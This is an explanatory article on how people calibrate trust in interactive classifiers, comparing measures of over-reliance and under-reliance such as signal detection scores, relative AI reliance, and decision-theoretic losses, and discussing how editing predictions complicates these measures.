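# Trust calibration and over-reliance in interactive human-AI classification systems

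## What does it mean to trust a classifier the right amount when you can edit it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of categories. The category it chooses is called its prediction, or label. Often a person then decides whether to accept the prediction. In an interactive classification system, that person can also change the label, or change part of what the program used to arrive at it. Researchers study how closely people's acceptance of predictions matches the accuracy of those predictions, and whether being able to edit improves the match.

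In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) worked with a classifier that identifies birds by comparing a new photograph with its training photographs. It first retrieves the 50 most similar training images. It then divides the new photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, compares each patch with the corresponding patches in those 50 images, and predicts a species from the closest matches. In one example, the photograph shows a Cardinal, but the classifier predicts Summer Tanager, another red bird, when it uses only patches covering the bird's body. The user can click on other patches and run the classifier again. When the selection includes the beak as well as the body, the prediction changes to Cardinal. The user then has to accept or reject the original label, Summer Tanager.

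Rejecting is correct here, but it would be a mistake on a photograph where the first label was right, however carefully the user had clicked around beforehand. Trusting this classifier the right amount means getting both kinds of case right, which takes more than a general feeling that the program is good or bad at birds.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from research on industrial and transport systems, defines trust as the attitude that a human or machine helper will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a model's prediction determine or shift one's own decision.

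Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is not worth the trouble. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Researchers therefore cannot infer more reliance from higher trust alone, or better decisions from more reliance alone.

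When a person can only accept or reject, each prediction ends in one of four ways.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Prediction is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting or overriding a right one. Discrimination is the ability to accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when person and model work together. In the bird task, rejecting a wrong prediction counts as a right decision. This is a little generous, because a birdwatcher who correctly rejects Summer Tanager may still write down the wrong species. When people can replace the label themselves, rejections of wrong predictions include both right and wrong final labels.

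### Calibration overall and case by case

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a model, or reliance on it, matches the model's reliability. Calibration can be good on average even when trust or reliance is badly mismatched on individual cases.

A user's acceptance rate can match a classifier's accuracy even if the user can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 photographs out of 100, and a user accepts 80 of its predictions at random. On average, 64 of the accepted predictions will be right and 16 wrong, and the user will reject 16 right predictions and 4 wrong ones. The user therefore judges about 68 predictions correctly, fewer than the 80 they would have judged correctly by accepting everything. A second user who accepts exactly the 80 right predictions has the same acceptance rate but judges all 100 correctly.

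Overall calibration is still useful, because someone who knows that a classifier is right about 80% of the time can decide whether to use it and for which jobs. If they can't tell which predictions are wrong, accepting all of them may even be sensible. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, though, because the person is merely complying with a system that happens to be accurate. Someone who accepts every prediction will miss the errors on the 20 photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and catching those errors is the reason to involve a person.

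Lee and See have finer terms for the same distinction. They use calibration for the correspondence between trust and capability, and resolution for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. They also define functional specificity, the degree to which trust depends on the abilities of particular parts or modes of a system, and temporal specificity, the degree to which it changes as those abilities vary over time or between situations. A user with high functional specificity might accept the bird classifier's cardinals but check its sparrows, and one with high temporal specificity might grow warier when the photographs are blurred. Case-by-case calibration needs both resolution and specificity.

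A recent experiment suggests that information about a system can affect people's trust in its individual predictions differently from their trust in the system as a whole. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 predictions about whether skin lesions were melanomas. Each prediction came with a malignancy score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced it most. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and completed a questionnaire about the whole system before and after the series. For some participants, the introduction warned that slight rotation, blurring or changes in brightness could greatly alter the predictions. Of the introductions compared, only this one reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual predictions. Calibration did not improve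 over the 15 cases.

The participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, so a questionnaire item about "trust" may measure something closer to a guess about correctness. They gave ratings without having to accept or reject anything, so the ratings are evidence about trust and only indirectly about reliance.

### Misuse, disuse and two biases

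The vocabulary is older than machine-learning classifiers. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in places such as aircraft cockpits, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for what is left to the human operator.

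Lee and See attribute misuse to trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and disuse to trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The decision in cases like these is mostly whether to leave a machine running, though Lee and See concede that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification. With a classifier, a person can decide whether to rely on it for each photograph. Researchers can therefore observe calibration case by case, and over-reliance and under-reliance now usually refer to single predictions.

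Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that also describes the mechanism: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor makes an omission error, for example, by checking the lesions a program has marked and overlooking one it has not.

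Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance as the table defines it. A birdwatcher may study a photograph for five minutes, compare the beaks, and still mistakenly accept the classifier's label of Summer Tanager because they don't know enough about birds. This is over-reliance but not automation bias, since they examined the photograph instead of simply trusting the classifier. The difference matters for design because an interface that makes people look more carefully can help only those who know what to look for.

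People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a better statistical one. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had turned out, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's. The bonus paid one dollar for each estimate, out of ten, that was close enough to the true result.

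Across the studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. The experiment shows that people gave up a useful tool, but because they had to use the model for all ten estimates or none, it could not show whether they would have sorted its good forecasts from its bad ones.

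Article 14 of the EU's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. It requires that high-risk AI systems be provided to users in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of automation bias and disregard, override or reverse an output (European Commission, *Article 14*). This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

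### What a person can edit

An override is the simplest edit. The user deletes "Summer Tanager" and types "Cardinal". This corrects the record for this photograph but doesn't change the classifier, which can still make the same mistake on the next similar bird. Many annotation tools work this way, giving the reviewer a form pre-filled with the model's label.

One step further back, the user can edit the evidence, meaning the parts of the input that the model uses, such as the patches in the bird study. Choosing new patches produces a new prediction for the same photograph without changing the model. Users in that study still had to judge the original label, so the edit served as a probe, showing what the classifier would have predicted from the beak, for example. In another system, the same click could count as a correction, with the new prediction recorded directly.

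Some models also let users edit concepts. A concept is a feature with a name people understand, such as "striped chest", that the model detects before it predicts a label. A concept bottleneck model computes the label from the concepts, so a user who sees that the chest has no stripes can switch that concept off, which may change the label. This edit too affects only the photograph on the screen.

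Editing a rule or feature has wider effects. If a user removes a rule that links a red body to Summer Tanager, or stops the model from using the background colour, the change applies to every later photograph that the rule or feature would have affected. It may fix the case that prompted it but break several others that the user never sees.

Last, a person can give feedback meant for retraining. *Visual Probing and Correction of Object Recognition Models with Interactive user feedback* (2020) describes a system in which users look through the images where a model has predicted a certain object and pick out the false positives. They can also export corrected coordinates to update the model, but its behavior doesn't change until someone carries out that update.

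Whether an edit affects only one case or later ones too depends partly on what happens behind the interface. A corrected label saved to a database is an override, but it also becomes feedback if a developer trains the next version of the classifier on that database. The reviewer may not know whether this will happen.

Trust calibration depends on whether an edit changes a single case or the model itself. Editing a single case doesn't change the model's reliability, so what the user has learned about its strengths and weaknesses still holds. Changing the rules or retraining the model may make it better or worse, which changes how much the user should trust it.

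### Two expectations about editing

The hope is that editing exposes errors. Nguyen and colleagues built their interface on the idea that users who see if, when and how a model changes its output will understand it better than users who get one fixed explanation. The Cardinal example shows how this might work. If a label flips as soon as the beak comes into view, the evidence for it was weak, and a user who sees the flip has a reason to reject the label that they couldn't get from the original screen.

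*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them". This is welcome when people are ignoring a good forecasting model, but less so when reviewers need to catch a classifier's mistakes, because editing may make them feel in control of a prediction and more willing to accept it, whether or not it is right.

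The hopeful view may also be wrong to assume that people who discover errors become choosier. In the 2015 experiments, participants who watched a model err were less willing to use it at all. A user who keeps finding faults by editing might likewise start rejecting every prediction, including the correct ones.

A rise in team accuracy also doesn't show which expectation was correct. Suppose that a user accepts 80% of the classifier's correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones without editing, and 90% and 50% with editing. The user now relies on the classifier more, accepting more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones, but is no better at telling them apart, since the gap is 40 points both times. If the classifier is right on 80 photographs out of 100, the number of correct verdicts rises from 76 to 82, because most of the extra acceptances are of correct predictions. If it is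 right on 50, the number stays at 70. If it is right on only 30, the number falls from 66 to 62.

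## How are over-reliance and under-reliance measured?

In most experiments on reliance, a person (the judge) gets advice from a model (the advisor) and makes the final decision. This setup, which psychologists call the judge-advisor framework, comes from research on advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a classifier's advice is a single label, so researchers can treat each decision as an acceptance or a rejection. But researchers count these decisions in different ways, and the same person can come out as over-reliant on one measure and under-reliant on another.

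### Acceptance of right and wrong predictions

Suppose that people must decide whether each of 100 skin lesions is a melanoma, and that a model gets 80 of them right. There are only two possible labels, so rejecting the model's label means choosing the other one, and anyone who rejects a wrong prediction ends up with the right answer. The simplest measures are two rates:

Over-reliance = wrong predictions accepted ÷ all wrong predictions

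Under-reliance = right predictions rejected ÷ all right predictions

Here is how two people might do.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 20% |
| Overall acceptance | 84% | 80% |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 68% |

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are hard to interpret separately. For example, someone who rejected every prediction would have an over-reliance rate of zero but a team accuracy of 20%. Yet of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

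A single score that merges the two rates can also rise without any evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a model's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice also did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice.

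### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, turns the two acceptance rates into one number for discrimination and another for willingness to accept. It assumes that each prediction leaves a person with some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right predictions make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the person accepts whenever the impression passes a threshold. If H is the share of right predictions that the person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

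d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The first number, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong predictions make. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, gives the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the person accepts readily.

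For Person A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, and c is −0.77. For Person B, d′ is 0 and c is −0.84. They are about equally willing to accept predictions, but only A shows any ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

Person B does no better than the user described earlier who accepted 80 predictions at random. But B's acceptance rate exactly matches the model's accuracy, while A's is slightly too high, so anyone comparing averages would wrongly conclude that B is better calibrated.

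Person A can partly tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the team does no better than the model alone, because A catches 8 errors and rejects 8 right predictions. If the theory's assumptions hold, someone with A's d′ would do best here by accepting even more predictions, about 97% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance would rise from 60% to 80%, but team accuracy would also rise slightly, to about 82%, because right predictions are four times as common as wrong ones. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma worse than an unnecessary biopsy would want people to be warier of the prediction "harmless" than of the prediction "melanoma".

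The formulas also need a reasonable number of cases. If a participant accepts all the wrong predictions, or none of them, z is infinite and researchers have to adjust the rate or pool data across participants. This happens often when each participant sees few errors.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, take another route to the same distinction. For someone who cannot discriminate, they show that the expected team accuracy is

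a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the acceptance rate and p the model's accuracy. With both at 80%, this gives Person B's 68%. Someone who accepts 80% of this model's predictions could reach anything from 60% to 100%, depending on which ones they accept. Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance, Q, by where a person falls within the possible range. B scores 0.2. A's range runs from 64% to 96%, so A scores 0.5.

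They recommend Q for comparing studies that use different models, but it is not well suited to this. Someone who accepts 60% of predictions at random from a model that is right 60% of the time gets a Q of 0.4, twice B's score, although neither can tell right predictions from wrong ones (d′ is zero for both).

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Other common measures ignore whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the model's, which is 84% for Person A. It includes every case in which A would have chosen the same label without any help. To remove those cases, researchers can ask for the person's own answer before showing the prediction:

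Switch fraction = switches to the model's label ÷ cases where the person first disagreed

Suppose that Person A answers alone first and gets 70 of the 100 lesions right. Where the model is right, A agrees with it from the start in 60 cases and disagrees in 20. Where the model is wrong, A starts with the right label in 10 cases and the same wrong label as the model in the other 10. After seeing the predictions, A switches to the model's label in 12 of the 20 disagreements where the model is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong, which gives the same 72 right and 12 wrong acceptances as before. The switch fraction is 14 out of 30, or 47%, so A often adopts the model's label after disagreeing with it. However, a person who switched in all 10 disagreements where the model is wrong and only 4 where it is right would have the same switch fraction.

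For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If someone puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, sees that the model says 80%, and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down. The measure records partial movement towards the advice, which accept-or-reject counts miss. It is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, and it is just as high when the advice makes a good estimate worse. With two labels, each weight is 0 or 1, so the average is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's label.

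### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combined first answers with correctness. They proposed a pair of measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

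Person A's RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and A's RSR is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A accepted 12 wrong predictions, but in 10 of those cases A had already made the same mistake alone. The RSR counts only the other two as over-reliance, because in those A gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the difference between these two kinds of case matters ethically as well as statistically. A study can detect it only if it records people's first answers.

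For Person A, RAIR and RSR use only the 30 disagreements and discard the other 70 cases. They therefore miss any harm in the 10 cases where A and the model made the same mistake and the model's agreement may have stopped A from looking again.

Researchers also have to read RAIR and RSR together, because a person who never switches has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. Schemmer and colleagues analysed 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the model most. The other half had an average RAIR of 29.6% and an average RSR of 71.9%, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it seems to reflect more that they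 seldom changed their minds.

With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9% while RSR barely changed, at 69.5%. The gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice therefore widened from about 1 percentage point to 8, although the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

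The pair also shows whether the team is more accurate than the model. This happens only if the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice more often than they reject a right prediction. For Person A both numbers are 8, so team accuracy stays at 80%.

### Counting what mistakes cost

All of these measures score an acceptance by its outcome, which can be unfair. If a model is 90% likely to be right about a lesion and the person is 60% likely, following the model is sensible even when the model turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the model's.

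They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when the two differ, which for Person A is the switch fraction, 47%. They then calculate four scores. In the melanoma example, with one point for each right answer, these are:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the person and always following the model. The person alone gets 70 and the model gets 80, so R₀ is 80.
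- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the available information always reveals who is right, only the 10 cases in which both are wrong are lost, and R is 90.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is what the ideal decision-maker would score with A's reliance level. Following the model in only 14 disagreements, it would pick 14 in which the model is right, and it would keep A's answer in the other 16, of which 10 are right. Adding the 60 cases in which both were right from the start makes 84.
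- The person's actual score, B, is 80.

From these come two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Person A's reliance loss is 0.6 and discrimination loss is 0.4. They add up to 1, which means A captures none of the possible gain from combining person and model. By this measure, A relies on the model too little, because A follows it in only 14 of the 30 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 20.

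The separation changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer law-school admission questions with AI advice and found that explanations did not improve performance. They suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but found that this excess reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

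The benchmark is the main weakness, because researchers usually can't know how much a photograph or a text reveals about who is right. Treating every case as fully knowable, as in the example, overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues also compute a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions did not change. Another weakness is that the framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the model's, so it doesn't fit people who edit part of a prediction and arrive at a third answer.

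### One person, five verdicts

Person A's behaviour has not changed from one measure to the next, but the verdict on it has.

| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Person A |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of all wrong predictions | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Right first answers given up, out of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all first disagreements | 2 ÷ 30 | 7% |
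| Acceptance rate above the model's accuracy (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 84% − 80% | 4 points too high |
| Reliance level above the ideal one (Guo and colleagues) | 47% − 67% | 20 points too low |

Studies differ in this way. Raees and Papangelis use the first definition in the body of their review and the third in its appendix. They sort the 22 experiments by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten follow a traditional view, which is based only on whether people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two take what the review calls the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. When person and model make the same mistake from the start, it counts as over-reliance on the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" on the dominance view, but Schemmer and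 colleagues don't count it.

The most common measure in the review is the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments report. Ten report RAIR, nine report RSR, and eight each report the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. The field as a whole probably uses cruder measures than these figures suggest, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Two papers that both report a fall in over-reliance may have measured different things, so readers need to check which denominator each one used before comparing them.

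### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Schemmer and colleagues also gave participants a trust questionnaire after the task, asking them to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", from 1 to 7. Ratings of this kind predict behaviour, but not strongly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice.

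In Schemmer and colleagues' data the links were much weaker, with standardised effects of 0.06 on RAIR and −0.05 on RSR. People who trusted the model more tended to take more of its right advice but also to give up more of their own right answers, so a trust score could not have identified the people who discriminated well. Trust scores also did not reflect the effect of explanations, which raised RAIR by nine points while average trust stayed almost the same, at 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them.

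Part of the reason is that a questionnaire records one opinion of the whole system, while acceptance varies from case to case. Person A and Person B could both honestly answer 5 out of 7. Acceptance also depends on factors other than trust, such as perceived risk and people's confidence in their own answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. Some acceptances, including 70 of Person A's 84, require no trust because the person had already reached the same answer.

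### How the design of a study changes the result

Experimenters control the model's error rate and often set it higher than it would be in use. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They did this because at 86% accuracy the model would have made about two errors in 16 reviews, far too few to measure how people respond to them.

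The choice has large effects on team accuracy, though. Suppose Person A accepts 90% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones, regardless of the model's accuracy. With a model that is right half the time, team accuracy is 65%, and A appears to add 15 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, team accuracy is 87.5%, and A appears to subtract 7.5 points. A's acceptance rates would probably change with the model's accuracy as well. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. An over-reliance rate measured in an experiment with many model errors may therefore poorly predict the rate in a workplace where errors are rare.

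Results also depend on which cases people see. Ventura and colleagues divided skin-lesion predictions into five sets of 15 and gave each participant one set. The set explained substantially more of the variation in results than the different introductions the experiment was meant to compare. In short experiments, a reviewer who adds nothing can also appear useful by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its predictions at random, the team will beat the model 18% of the time.

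Many conclusions also depend on knowing how well people do without the model. Person A's team accuracy of 80% is an improvement if A gets 70% right alone and a loss if A gets 85%. When participants don't give first answers, a separate unaided group can supply the comparison. Such a group shows how hard the cases are for people in general, but not whether a particular participant would have made a particular mistake anyway. Unaided performance also shows whether combining human and model answers could have improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model performed so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers. Participants therefore had little chance of beating the model.

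Asking participants to answer before they see the advice provides a baseline for comparison but changes the task. People may stick to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues concede that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found that answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. When people answered first, their acceptance rate was closer to the model's accuracy, but their final decisions were less accurate than when they saw the advice from the start.

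Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and only 4 showed the advice immediately in at least some conditions. People who review a classifier's output at work usually see its label before they have formed a view. The rates of switching to wrong advice in these experiments may well be lower than the rate at which such reviewers accept wrong labels.

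## What should be measured when people edit an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it?

Most of the measures described so far compare a person's final answer with a single piece of advice, which works when the model makes one prediction per case. But a classifier that runs again after each edit may make several predictions for the same photograph, so researchers have to decide which one to compare with the final answer.

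### Agreement with which prediction?

The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance don't specify which prediction to compare with the user's answer when an edit changes the prediction. Suppose a photograph shows a Summer Tanager and the bird classifier predicts Summer Tanager. The user has doubts about the beak, selects the patches that cover it and reruns the classifier, which now predicts Cardinal. The user records Cardinal. This is under-reliance if we compare the answer with the first prediction, because the user rejected a correct label, but over-reliance if we compare it with the last one, because the user accepted a wrong label.

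The choice can greatly change a user's overall score. Here is how someone might handle 20 photographs if every edit produces a label the classifier has not yet predicted for that photograph.

| What the user does | Photographs | Matches first prediction | Matches last prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first label without editing | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Edits and records the newest label | 6 | No | Yes |
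| Edits, then goes back to the first label | 3 | Yes | No |
| Edits twice and records the middle label | 2 | No | No |
| Edits, then types a label the model never predicted | 1 | No | No |

The user agrees with the first prediction 55% of the time, the last one 70% of the time, and at least one prediction 95% of the time.

A person who agrees with the classifier after an edit may not have relied on it. For example, one birdwatcher might recognise a Cardinal on sight and keep trying patches until the classifier predicts Cardinal, while another who doesn't know the species clicks on the same patches and believes the result. Only the second let the model determine the answer, but their logs would be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask for each person's own answer before the first prediction and again after each new one.

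Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem because their participants judged only the original label, even though those who could edit saw about three predictions per photograph on average. As a result, the experiment doesn't show which species participants would have recorded.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Where the model's label is already in the form, researchers usually count what reviewers leave and what they change:

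Undercorrection = wrong suggestions left unchanged ÷ all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection = right suggestions changed ÷ all right suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used rates of this kind when people checked emissions figures labelled as AI suggestions. If reviewers can only mark a suggestion as right or wrong, these rates are the same as the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. A test has to measure both, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also argues.

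Undercorrection and overcorrection rates are not enough when reviewers enter their own answers, because a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose that 80 of 100 suggested labels are right, and a reviewer changes 4 of those to wrong labels. Of the 20 wrong labels, the reviewer leaves 8, corrects 9 and changes 3 to a different wrong label. Undercorrection is 40% and overcorrection is 5%. The reviewer spotted 12 errors but corrected only 9, so 85 of the final labels are right. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to type in the correct figure, but when measuring accuracy they counted every wrong suggestion marked as incorrect as a success, whatever the participant typed. By that method, this reviewer would score 88%.

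### Partial edits, reversals and experiments

A person editing an answer may fix one part and leave another. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people could use AI-generated text when writing responses based on a reference document. When the AI text included a hallucination, meaning made-up content, some people copied it exactly or with a minor edit. Others added a correct response after it, removed some of the information, or added material from the document. It's hard to say which of these count as accepting the text. The paper classed people as over-reliant if they used hallucinated responses more often than the median user. The median was zero, so a single use was enough, perhaps even if the person had deleted the false part.

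It is more informative to score each part of the answer separately, including parts the user never touched, by recording whether it was right before and after the edit. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-logging tool that drafts a record from a photograph of a meal. The user explains in words what is wrong, and the AI regenerates the record. A different food comes with different portion sizes, which determine the weights and nutrients, so one correction can alter numbers the user never mentioned. The user then has to check the new version. If the AI introduces a mistake when regenerating the record, an undercorrection rate based on the first version will miss it.

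The 30 people who tried the tool found it less work than editing the record by hand, and they rated it higher for trust and control. But Liu and colleagues had told them what the meals contained and how they were prepared, so the study mostly tested how easily people could make corrections they already knew were needed.

A reversal is an edit that the user takes back. In the table of 20 photographs, the user ends up with the first label 11 times, including 3 times after seeing an alternative. A record of final answers would show all 11 as plain acceptances. A reversal is a successful check if the first label was right, but if it was wrong, the user had a reason to doubt it and went back to it anyway.

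People also edit to find out how a model behaves. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (2018) presents a tool that lets users paint out part of a photograph and see how an image classifier's output changes. Someone who paints out a bird's beak doesn't think the beak is a mistake, so counting this as a correction would overstate how often people disagree with the model. Researchers may not be able to tell the purpose of an edit from clicks alone, but an interface can have separate buttons for trying a change and for saving it, much as the food-logging tool asks users to approve a regenerated record before it becomes final. Researchers can then judge corrections by whether they repair the answer, and experiments by whether people make better decisions afterward.

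### Why an edited answer can still be anchored

Frequent editing seems to show that people are thinking for themselves. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) recorded what 18 volunteers did with a model's suggestions while labelling surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it, and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Each labelled five videos from scratch and five in which the model had already filled in the segments.

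| What happened to the suggested segments | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 24.2% |
| Start or end moved | 64.7% |
| Relabelled | 50.1% |
| Split or merged | 56.8% |
| Deleted | 0% |

The kinds of edit overlap, and the segments people changed had more than two kinds on average, so the volunteers did not simply approve whatever they saw. Anchoring, the pull of a final judgment towards a value seen first, is still possible because people can edit a great deal and still work within the structure the model gave them. Anchoring could explain the zero in the last row, but so could the task itself. The volunteers were dividing videos into segments, so they could deal with a bad suggestion by relabelling it or merging it with its neighbour.

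Other results from the study are just as hard to interpret. With suggestions, people's start times for the same event varied less (the standard deviation fell from 1.10 to 0.80), as did their end times (from 2.10 to 1.21). The variety of labels hardly changed. The suggestions may have removed careless differences in timing, or they may have moved everyone's timings closer to the same arbitrary boundary. The study had no correct answer to check against, and Gutiérrez and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

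A direct test of reliance would give different people different suggestions for the same video. Suppose one group sees an event marked as starting at 10 seconds and another sees it marked at 20. Everyone moves the boundary, and the groups' average answers are 13 and 17 seconds. The 10-second difference between the suggestions produced a 4-second difference between the answers, so 40% of the gap remained after editing. A count of acceptances would show no reliance, because everyone changed the suggestion.

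### Noticing an error and acting on it

People may also notice an error without changing anything. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing and changing separately. Its AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with false ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors could be analysed.

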